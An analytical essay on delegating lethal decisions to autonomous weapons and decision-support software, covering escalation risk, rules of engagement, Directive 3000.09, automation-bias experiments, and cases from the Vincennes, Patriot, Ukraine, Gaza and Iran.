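The two states may also have different incentives. Robert Work thought autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian governments because they let a few people hold the power to act. Horowitz adds that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, since a fighter pilot can turn his weapons on the regime. With robotic weapons, a few loyalists could run a large force from a command post. But an autocrat who wants to control everything may be reluctant to let software decide.

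If an autocrat's domestic worries make delegation attractive whatever others do, a rival that would prefer mutual restraint cannot have it. In the second game, the rival's best reply to a state that will certainly delegate is to delegate as well, since 1 is better than 0. It may also delegate merely because it suspects the other state will. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2019) argues that belief in an AI race is itself the danger, because it encourages everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. This is true in the second game, where officials who persuade each other that the race is inevitable lower *p* and can bring about the outcome they predicted. In the first game the belief makes no difference, because both states would delegate anyway.

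### The American, Chinese and Russian drives

The United States has made faster adoption of AI an explicit goal in 2026. The Pentagon published an "AI First" strategy in January, and days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, speaking at a SpaceX site in Texas, endorsed Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute. In June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

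On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. He said it would spread autonomous and robotic weapons through the armed forces in "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). A four-star officer would lead it, and it would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct American forces.

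Vincent obtained the Pentagon memo that sets out the timetable. Officials are to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by 31 December 2026 and send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to begin operating ("initial operational capability") by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

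Most of this concerns how fast the United States can buy and field weapons. The memo's mission statement covers building cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention faster decisions in combat. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) also describes the command as a response to slow acquisition. A separate Pentagon directive covers how much human judgement is required when using these weapons.

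Fielding weapons quickly affects escalation. Scharre warns that competitors may cut short the testing of AI systems, which can fail in unfamiliar conditions. A large force of cheap drones also makes it harder to require a person to approve each attack, because many drones may find targets at once.

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI used throughout weapons, sensors and command. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that some Chinese scholars have described a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. The phrase is a warning as well as an ambition, since an army that reached this point might win battles that its commanders could no longer direct. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, which Horowitz treats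 as evidence of a shared interest in avoiding inadvertent war. The agreement does not cover conventional weapons, and there is much less evidence about which conventional decisions Chinese commanders would delegate to machines.

Russia's statements are bolder. President Putin has said that whoever leads in AI will become "ruler of the world", a line Horowitz quoted at a talk that Sullivan describes in *NTI Seminar*. Russia has also announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, although analysts disagree about how close it is to deployment. Horowitz suggests that such projects appeal to Russia because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces. The clearest evidence of Russian practice comes from Ukraine, where the Lowy Institute reports that both sides are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors with autonomous AI. Heavy jamming gives both armies a reason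 to use drones that can finish an attack without a link to an operator, whether or not they want faster decisions.

### What buying autonomous weapons reveals

Buying autonomous weapons is weak evidence that a state would let machines widen a war. About 40 militaries have deployed weapons with autonomous modes, many of them defences like the Phalanx gun, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Dozens of governments bought such weapons decades ago to protect ships or bases, and kept the decision about retaliation for themselves.

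Some weapons search for their own targets. Israel's Harpy drone, which countries including South Korea and India have, circles over an area and dives on radars it detects. The person who decides to launch it accepts that it may hit a radar nobody specifically chose. Hitting a radar on another state's territory could cross an escalation threshold. But a government can keep its Harpys in storage during a crisis, or require its own approval before anyone launches them across a border.

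To judge a state's willingness to give up control, a rival would therefore need to know what the state's weapons may attack, where, for how long, and who can call them off. States rarely publish this, but their exercises may offer clues. If a navy regularly practises losing contact with headquarters and has its drones carry on attacking rather than return home, it may be preparing to let them do the same in war.

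Purchases can also narrow a government's later choices, even if nobody planned to give up control. An army that has replaced crewed aircraft with drones, but trained too few people to supervise them, may find in a war that it must either let the drones choose targets or hardly use them.

Technology seems to have played a secondary role in past escalation. In a study that Grauer also reviews, Caitlin Talmadge found that new weapons and command systems in the Cold War rarely created reasons to escalate by themselves, though they could intensify existing political and military pressures. People still made the important decisions when using those systems, so her finding is less reassuring about weapons that make such decisions automatically. It does suggest that a state's political aims are a better guide to its behaviour than the weapons it has.

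### Is delegation necessary?

Hill and Gerras (2024), who both teach at the US Army War College, go further than most writers on the race. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they argue that military AI with the power to kill without human intervention is "probably inevitable", though they do not welcome it.

They argue against the common view that people and machines together will outperform either alone. They accept for the sake of argument that people have abilities machines lack, but say those abilities are of little use in a system that runs too fast for people. Sensors, drones and networks will produce more decisions, and more complex ones, than people can handle. When one decision comes late, the next relies on older information, and the delays accumulate. People under this pressure will find ways to keep up, such as approving many actions at once or accepting whatever the machine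 recommends. An army that insists on human control would then be slowed down without gaining that control.

This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot in a large battle. It rests mostly on reasoning about how people behave under pressure and a few accounts from users of an Israeli targeting system. Hill and Gerras do not compare an army that delegates with one that does not. They also assume that human decisions cause much of the delay, which is often untrue of long-range strikes. They are writing about high-intensity war, after leaders have chosen to fight. Their argument does not require a machine to decide whether to extend the war to another country.

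Critics reply that speed has no value if it brings a faster defeat or a war nobody wanted. Horowitz said at the seminar that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner. Scharre adds that political leaders may find a war harder to limit or end when their own forces act faster than they can decide. Even a side that gains an early advantage could then face a larger war.

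Suppose mutual delegation would probably lead to such a war, making it worth −2 to each state in the first game instead of 1. A state whose rival delegates then does better to keep decisions with humans, because it gets 0 instead of −2, so its rival's delegation is no longer a reason to delegate. But a state that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will not delegate still expects to gain by delegating.

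The disagreement therefore depends on whether a government considers a quick defeat worse than an unwanted war. A government defending its capital might reasonably think so and hand decisions to machines, but one disputing an uninhabited reef would have a much weaker case for taking the same risk.

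## Decisions made in advance: modes, rules of engagement and operating limits

A government that delegates attacks to machines still makes choices about those attacks, but earlier. Delegation in advance means authorising a subordinate or a machine to use force later, under stated conditions, without asking again. Several people set those conditions, and none of them has to be watching when the weapon fires. Political leaders approve the rules of engagement, commanders choose where and for how long the weapon may operate, crews select its mode, and engineers have already written the software that recognises a target.

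### How an air-defence crew delegates a shot

Patriot is an American ground-based system that defends bases and cities, and Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. Versions differ and some settings are secret, but the crews of both make their main decisions in roughly the same order.

A senior air-defence commander first sets the weapon control status, which fixes how much evidence a crew needs before firing at an aircraft.

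| Status | When the crew may fire | An aircraft nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Hold fire |
| Weapons tight | Only at aircraft they have identified as hostile | Hold fire |
| Weapons free | At any aircraft they have not identified as friendly | May fire |

Suppose a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder flies towards the battery. The crew may shoot it down under weapons free but not under weapons tight, so the commander who chose the status, perhaps hours earlier, has largely decided whether the pilot lives. Commanders usually give crews more freedom against ballistic missiles, because no airliner flies like one.

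The threat criteria come next. The software checks each radar track against a description of a threat, using the track's speed, height, heading and reply to an electronic identification signal. An Aegis crew can add its own rules, called doctrine statements. One might cover anything flying towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second.

The crew then chooses whether to approve each shot or use an automatic mode, in which the software fires at whatever meets the criteria. The captain can restrict automatic fire to a narrow class of threats, such as low, fast missiles, and leave decisions about aircraft to people.

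While the system is running, an operator can cancel an engagement or switch back to a manual mode. American air defenders have two emergency orders. "Cease fire" stops new shots but lets interceptors already in the air carry on, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to destroy those interceptors if they can. Either order has to come within the decision window, which may be only seconds long. People have a better chance of preventing a bad shot earlier, when they write the criteria, because loose criteria can lead the system to classify an allied aircraft as a missile, as happened with Patriot in 2003.

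This kind of delegation usually carries little risk of escalation, because the weapon acts only against things that come close to what it defends, and anyone who sends a missile there has already chosen to attack.

### Limits on a weapon that searches

A weapon that searches for targets needs tighter instructions. Its commander can limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and set conditions under which the weapon needs renewed approval. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, already requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of their commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator.

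Limits on time and area reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide, and every 100 square kilometres contains, on average, one farm vehicle that its software would mistake for a rocket launcher. In two hours, the drone searches 200 square kilometres and comes across about two of these vehicles. If the commander allows only half an hour, it searches 50 square kilometres and finds, on average, one vehicle every two missions.

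A limit on the number of attacks is harder to apply to a group of drones. If 40 drones may each attack once, the group can carry out 40 attacks. A commander who wants no more than ten attacks must either launch only ten drones or use drones that keep a shared count by radio, which an enemy can jam.

Asking a person again for approval also requires a radio link. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that a weapon should pause before any high-stakes action and abort if approval does not arrive in time. The level of approval would depend on the target. A drone could move or collect more data by itself, but would need a person's consent to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Oktenli also wants this check to sit outside the AI system, so that deceiving the AI is not enough to get permission to fire.

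If drones must abandon an attack when they cannot request human approval, an enemy could protect its forces by jamming communications. Commanders will be tempted to drop this requirement in the battles where they are least able to follow what their drones are doing.

### An attack inside every limit

Even a weapon that obeys all these limits can widen a war, because the political meaning of an attack can change after the commander gives the order. Suppose States A and B are fighting a limited war over a border province. At 06:00 a commander in A launches 12 autonomous drones against B's truck-mounted rocket launchers. At 10:20 one drone finds and destroys a launcher.

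| Limit | The commander's order | The attack at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | One model of rocket launcher | A launcher of that model |
| Area | A box 60 km by 40 km inside the province | 15 km from the nearest edge |
| Duration | 06:00 to 14:00 | 4 hours 20 minutes after launch |
| Number of attacks | One for each drone | This drone's first |
| Asking again | If a civilian vehicle is within 200 metres | None nearby |

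But B had bought its launchers from a larger neighbour, State C. At 08:00 C moved some of its own launchers into the province to show support for B, and announced the move. The drone destroyed one of C's launchers and killed five of its soldiers. State A has now attacked a third country, whose leaders must decide whether to join the war.

This is inadvertent escalation. Better target recognition would not have prevented it, because the launchers were identical. Requiring a person to approve the attack would have helped only if that person had heard C's announcement. An operator who had only the drone's video would probably have approved the attack. But headquarters can phone an operator, and it has no way to reach a drone without a radio link.

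A shorter mission would have reduced the danger. If important political changes come at random, once a day on average, the chance of at least one during an eight-hour mission is about 28 per cent (1 − e^(−8/24)). For a two-hour mission it is about 8 per cent. State A could still search for eight hours by launching four two-hour missions in a row, and someone would have to decide each time whether the orders still made sense. State A would need more drones or more flights, and would lose some search time flying in and out.

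Another approach is to make the weapon stop for mandatory human approval at "defined escalation thresholds", as Annett and Giordano (2026) propose in *Losing the Loop*. That works for a line that people can draw on a map beforehand, such as an international border. It would not have worked here, because no soldiers from C were in the province at 06:00, so nobody had a reason to make attacking them a threshold.

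### Delegation by area and target type in Ukraine

Two reported episodes in the war in Ukraine show commanders delegating attacks in this way. The earlier was a 2024 test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described to New Scientist in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they came across, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

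The people who launched the drones chose the area but put almost no limit on the type of target. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". The drones had no video feed or other link, so nobody could have called them back if a medic or a surrendering soldier had entered the area. The account relies mainly on Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack. He says his company has not repeated the test.

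The second episode was in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone was autonomous, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence. Ukrainian investigators believe that the operator of such a drone chooses a place, such as a petrol station, and a type of target that the software has learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. The drone then searches the place and selects the individual target.

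The drone flew in a group of about six. None of them was transmitting radio signals, and investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it doesn't show that they chose their own targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need such an antenna. The evidence that they did comes from Ukrainian experts, who examined unencrypted code on the computer and said it showed what the drone was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two of the drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

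The drone that killed the three people hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, also says that the civilians were not the target and that the drone miscalculated its flight path. Some headlines, such as Katola's (2026) *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, wrongly suggest that the choice of target led directly to the deaths. A strict limit on target type would not have saved them, because the failure was in navigation. Still, someone had sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city, where a crash was likely to hurt people.

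Neither episode widened the war. Russia and Ukraine were already attacking each other with drones every day, so neither government had much reason to treat one more strike as an escalation. The same drones could have a very different effect between two states not yet at war. Russia and Ukraine are continuing with the technology. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea.

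### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy doesn't forbid this kind of delegation. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. A commander could meet the standard by carefully choosing an area and a target type, then launching a weapon that attacks without further approval.

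The Pentagon kept this wording in its 2023 revision. The phrase has been central to the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision as a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old text. There is a reasonable case for flexible wording, since it makes sense for a person to judge every shot in a strike on a headquarters, but this is impossible when a gun is defending a ship. But the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is enough.

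The directive controls new autonomous weapons mainly through a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the military fields it. The reviewers check its reliability and security, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether it will stay within its time and area limits, and lawyers also review it.

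None of the listed criteria covers whether an attack that goes as planned could escalate a conflict. State A's drones might have passed the review, because the attack at 10:20 was consistent with what their commander intended at launch. But the directive requires commanders to follow the rules of engagement, so the political limits have to come from those rules.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised defences that fire at objects, not people, to protect ships, bases and vehicles from attacks that are large or leave little time to respond. This exemption covers most uses of Aegis and Patriot. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons at all. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but the general standard of human judgement still applies.

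Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator has selected only a model of tank. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be autonomous if its operators had told it to find propane tanks wherever it could. If they had selected the propane tanks at that one petrol station, it might count as semi-autonomous, in which case an American equivalent would need no senior review.

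### Who may set the limits

President Trump's June 2026 order to speed up military AI also required the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put the directive's main standard into law. Had Congress enacted it, the Pentagon could not have dropped the standard by rewriting its own policy.

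The committee's rules were part of its draft defence act for the 2027 fiscal year, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes in detail. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also says what a weapon needs:

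- a way for operators to supervise it, with enough data to do so;
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of how it selected its targets.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, set standards for testing and create a register of failures and near misses. Separately, it would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft would not ban them.

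These rules would be stricter than the directive in at least one respect. A drone with no antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia, cannot be supervised or stopped after launch, so it would seem to fail the test. The records could also help in a crisis, because a government that knew why its weapon had attacked could tell the other side. Much would depend on enforcement, and the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

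The committee voted 18 to 9 to send its bill to the full Senate, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The House draft instead called for guidelines on software that recommends or influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate rules had not become law by 8 December 2026, the date on a new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). They will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

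Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate's rules to a dispute over whether a supplier may also set limits. The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It adds that a California court had found that a parallel designation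 was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Trump's June order also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to Constantin's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026). The government can argue that elected leaders, not a contractor, should decide how the country fights. A supplier can answer that it knows best where its product is unreliable. Either way, a law would apply to every supplier, whereas a contract limits only one company's product, and rival governments could read the law.

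### Is advance control real control?

People have long given orders about force before knowing exactly how others would carry them out. A naval officer chooses where to lay mines without knowing which ship will hit one, and a sentry follows standing orders without asking a general for permission. Annett and Giordano argue that as weapons become more autonomous, human judgement moves into their design and authorisation. A commander who studies a small area and sends a drone there for half an hour may exercise more judgement than an operator who approves dozens of recommendations in a minute.

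Annett and Giordano also say that deciding in advance gives up deliberation at the moment of action. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, goes further and calls human control of a jammed drone behind enemy lines an illusion. Nobody can verify what the drone saw or attacked, or fully predict how software that has learned from data will respond to an unfamiliar scene. His main concern is legal responsibility, which better testing might partly address, but testing can't show what an attack will mean politically several hours later.

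Oktenli similarly argues that a weapon that completes an action before anyone can intervene has in practice acted without authority. This is too strong for a ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile, because the captain switched it to automatic for that purpose. It fits the case of the drone that killed State C's soldiers much better, because the drone's commander had never considered attacking them.

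Advance decisions to lay mines have already led to escalation. In April 1988 the American frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine in the Persian Gulf and nearly sank. Four days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms and sank or damaged several Iranian vessels. Iran could have foreseen something like this when it decided to lay mines in waters that American warships were using. But it could not control which ship would hit one or when, so it did not choose when to give the United States a reason to attack. American leaders still had four days to decide on their response.

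The comparison with standing orders is weaker. A sentry with orders to shoot intruders can notice that the person at the gate is a lost diplomat and call an officer, even if nobody wrote a rule about diplomats. A weapon may not recognise an exception that its designers and commander never thought of.

Advance control is most convincing when the order is recent and the person giving it can foresee both what the weapon will meet and how other governments will see the attack. A captain who turns on a ship's automatic defences as missiles approach can usually foresee both. A commander who sends drones across a province for eight hours can foresee much less, especially if other countries may be moving troops into it. In a fast-moving crisis, a short time limit probably does more to prevent escalation than a precise description of the target, because the description will fit a third country's launcher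 just as well.

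## Human approval of machine recommendations

The alternative to deciding hours in advance is to have a person approve each attack as it comes up. That person may notice that circumstances have changed since the commander gave the order, but may have very few options left by the time the request reaches them.

The request for approval usually comes from a decision-support system, software that ranks information, targets or options for a person who formally decides. Although this software may be unable to fire a weapon, it shapes the decision by selecting what the person sees, ordering the options and setting the pace. The organisation using it may also make refusing harder than agreeing.

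### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

Suppose State A is fighting a limited war with State B, and an officer in A's headquarters approves strikes on B's rocket forces. Overnight, drones photograph 4,000 vehicles. At 09:00 software recommends a missile strike on a communications truck used to direct the rocket fire, and at 09:01 the officer approves it.

| Step | What happens | What the officer loses |
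|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drones search the two valleys that rockets came from yesterday | Anything outside the valleys |
| Identification | The software labels each vehicle and keeps the 200 rocket-force vehicles it is at least 80 per cent sure of | The doubtful cases |
| Ranking | It sorts them by military value and displays ten | The other 190 |
| Framing | For the truck, it offers a strike by missile or by drone | The options of waiting, or of listening to the truck's radio |
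| Timing | A clock shows that the truck will probably leave in four minutes | Time to ask anyone |
| Approval | One click approves, but a refusal needs a written reason | An easy way to say no |

The software has correctly identified the truck, which is a lawful target. But the truck carries the only working link between B's general and his capital, where ministers are about to order a ceasefire. A's diplomats know this, but nobody has entered it into the software. Once the truck is destroyed, the general hears nothing from the capital, assumes it is under attack and fires his remaining rockets at A's cities.

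The software ranked targets by military value, which left out what the strike would mean politically, and it offered two ways to attack but no option to wait. The officer could have refused but saw no reason to. Annett and Giordano argue that ranking, framing and narrowing options in this way constrains a person's independent judgement.

Whoever set the 80 per cent cut-off also greatly influenced the scope of the war. If lowering it to 70 per cent doubled the list, the change would add 200 targets, probably more than the officer would refuse in the whole campaign.

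An officer who doubts a machine's recommendation still has a personal reason to approve it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) points out that an officer who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame, but one who accepts bad advice can blame the software.

### Experiments on automation bias

People also accept bad advice without noticing the error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it with simulated flying tasks. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its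 red zone.

Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They failed to check the aid even though they knew it made mistakes. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time.

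The aid still improved the total score, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67. Students with the aid got about 11 more of the 88 routine events right, but about six fewer of the other 12. By these figures, the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 is more than about twice as bad as a routine mistake. Mistaking an airliner for an attacker is far more than twice as bad, so a system can improve a crew's average performance and still make a disaster more likely.

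Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Ordering students to verify every instruction had no clear effect either. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These were students in a laboratory, so the exact rates don't carry over to a warship. Still, the result for pairs gives reason to doubt that requiring two signatures doubles the scrutiny.

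Knowledge of AI also affects how much people rely on it, though the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then usually received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

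People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after the AI advised them. The chance was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. These figures include both people who corrected a mistake on the AI's advice and people the AI misled, so they measure reliance, not error. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain because there were so few of them. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions on AI correctly.

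### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The combat system on the USS Vincennes was giving the crew mostly accurate information when they shot down an Iranian airliner. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a detailed review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

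On the morning of 3 July the ship was in a high-speed gunfight with Iranian boats, and one of its two guns had jammed. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield, and flew towards the ship. It was in the air for seven minutes. A crew member sent an electronic identification request, received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and reported the aircraft as an F-14. The code had probably come from another aircraft, because he had left his equipment set to the airfield's distance instead of adjusting it to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

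The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes after learning of the aircraft to decide whether to fire. The altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others believed the same. The aircraft was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

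The Aegis system's sensor data were accurate throughout. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reported that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. The Vincennes' crew expected an attack and misread the data as showing one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

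According to the chairman's review, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes too far in treating the case as the opposite of automation bias, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. Aegis gave the crew correct measurements but displayed them poorly. The large screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the captain had to look back and forth between displays to find what he needed.

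The rules also mattered. After an earlier attack on the frigate USS Stark, the navy had told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The chairman thought that, under these rules, Rogers would probably have fired even without the F-14 label or the false report of a descent, because the aircraft was unidentified, silent and approaching. He may have been too ready to defend the navy, since an accurate report that the aircraft was climbing could have made Rogers hesitate. But if he was right, correcting the crew's mistakes would probably not have saved the airliner without different rules or more distance between Rogers and the fight with the boats.

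### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq by trusting a machine that was wrong. On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait with a failed identification transponder. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to FlightGlobal, the newly trained crew was watching up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide, though more than the ten seconds mentioned earlier. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

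British and American investigators agreed that the crew had followed its rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too wide. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists as factors the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the fact that the battery was operating on its own. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures.

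After the Tornado loss, commanders tried to restore human control by keeping Patriot launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this contributed to another loss. Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the 1970s, had warned in 1992 about relying on its automatic mode.

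Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He had formal authority over the shot, but he meant only to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, so he had unknowingly ordered the shot. The interceptor found no missile and hit a nearby American F-18, killing the pilot.

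| | Vincennes | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Accurate data, poorly displayed | Took an aircraft for a missile; the aircraft's transponder failed | Reported a missile that did not exist |
| People | Misread the altitude and assigned a fighter's code to the airliner | Accepted the classification | Did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" |
| Rules and training | No need to wait for an attack | Wide criteria; crews learned to trust the software | Automatic mode remained on |

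The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles because it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. But Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the system faced nine missiles among 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

Those numbers help explain why the crews' trust was misplaced. Patriot made only 11 engagements, and two of them, nearly one in five, brought down a friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the same two losses are about one in 20,000, which makes the system look almost perfect. An operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the system is wrong when it reports a missile, and that rate can be high even if the system hardly ever mistakes a friendly aircraft for one. In a crisis before a war has started, when almost everything in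 the sky is harmless, the proportion of false alarms could be much higher.

### Targets and review time in Gaza and Iran

Militaries have used decision-support systems to choose targets in Gaza and Iran, usually without an incoming missile forcing a decision within seconds. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. The magazines +972 and Local Call interviewed anonymous intelligence sources, whose accounts Amoroso and colleagues summarise. Automation reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations, mainly to check that the person was male. Another said that superiors judged analysts by how many targets they produced.

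Kahn and colleagues dispute parts of this account. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

On either account, people above the analysts decided how fast to go or how much doubt to accept. An intelligence officer quoted by Hill and Gerras said there were always another 36,000 targets waiting. Reviewing that many would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Working eight hours a day, 25 people could do the longer reviews in a month, and an army at war could find 25 people. If the reviews really lasted 20 seconds, that was because commanders wanted more strikes sooner, not because the targets were about to attack. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time,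 as opposed to the inherent scarcity when missiles are on their way.

In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, report that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

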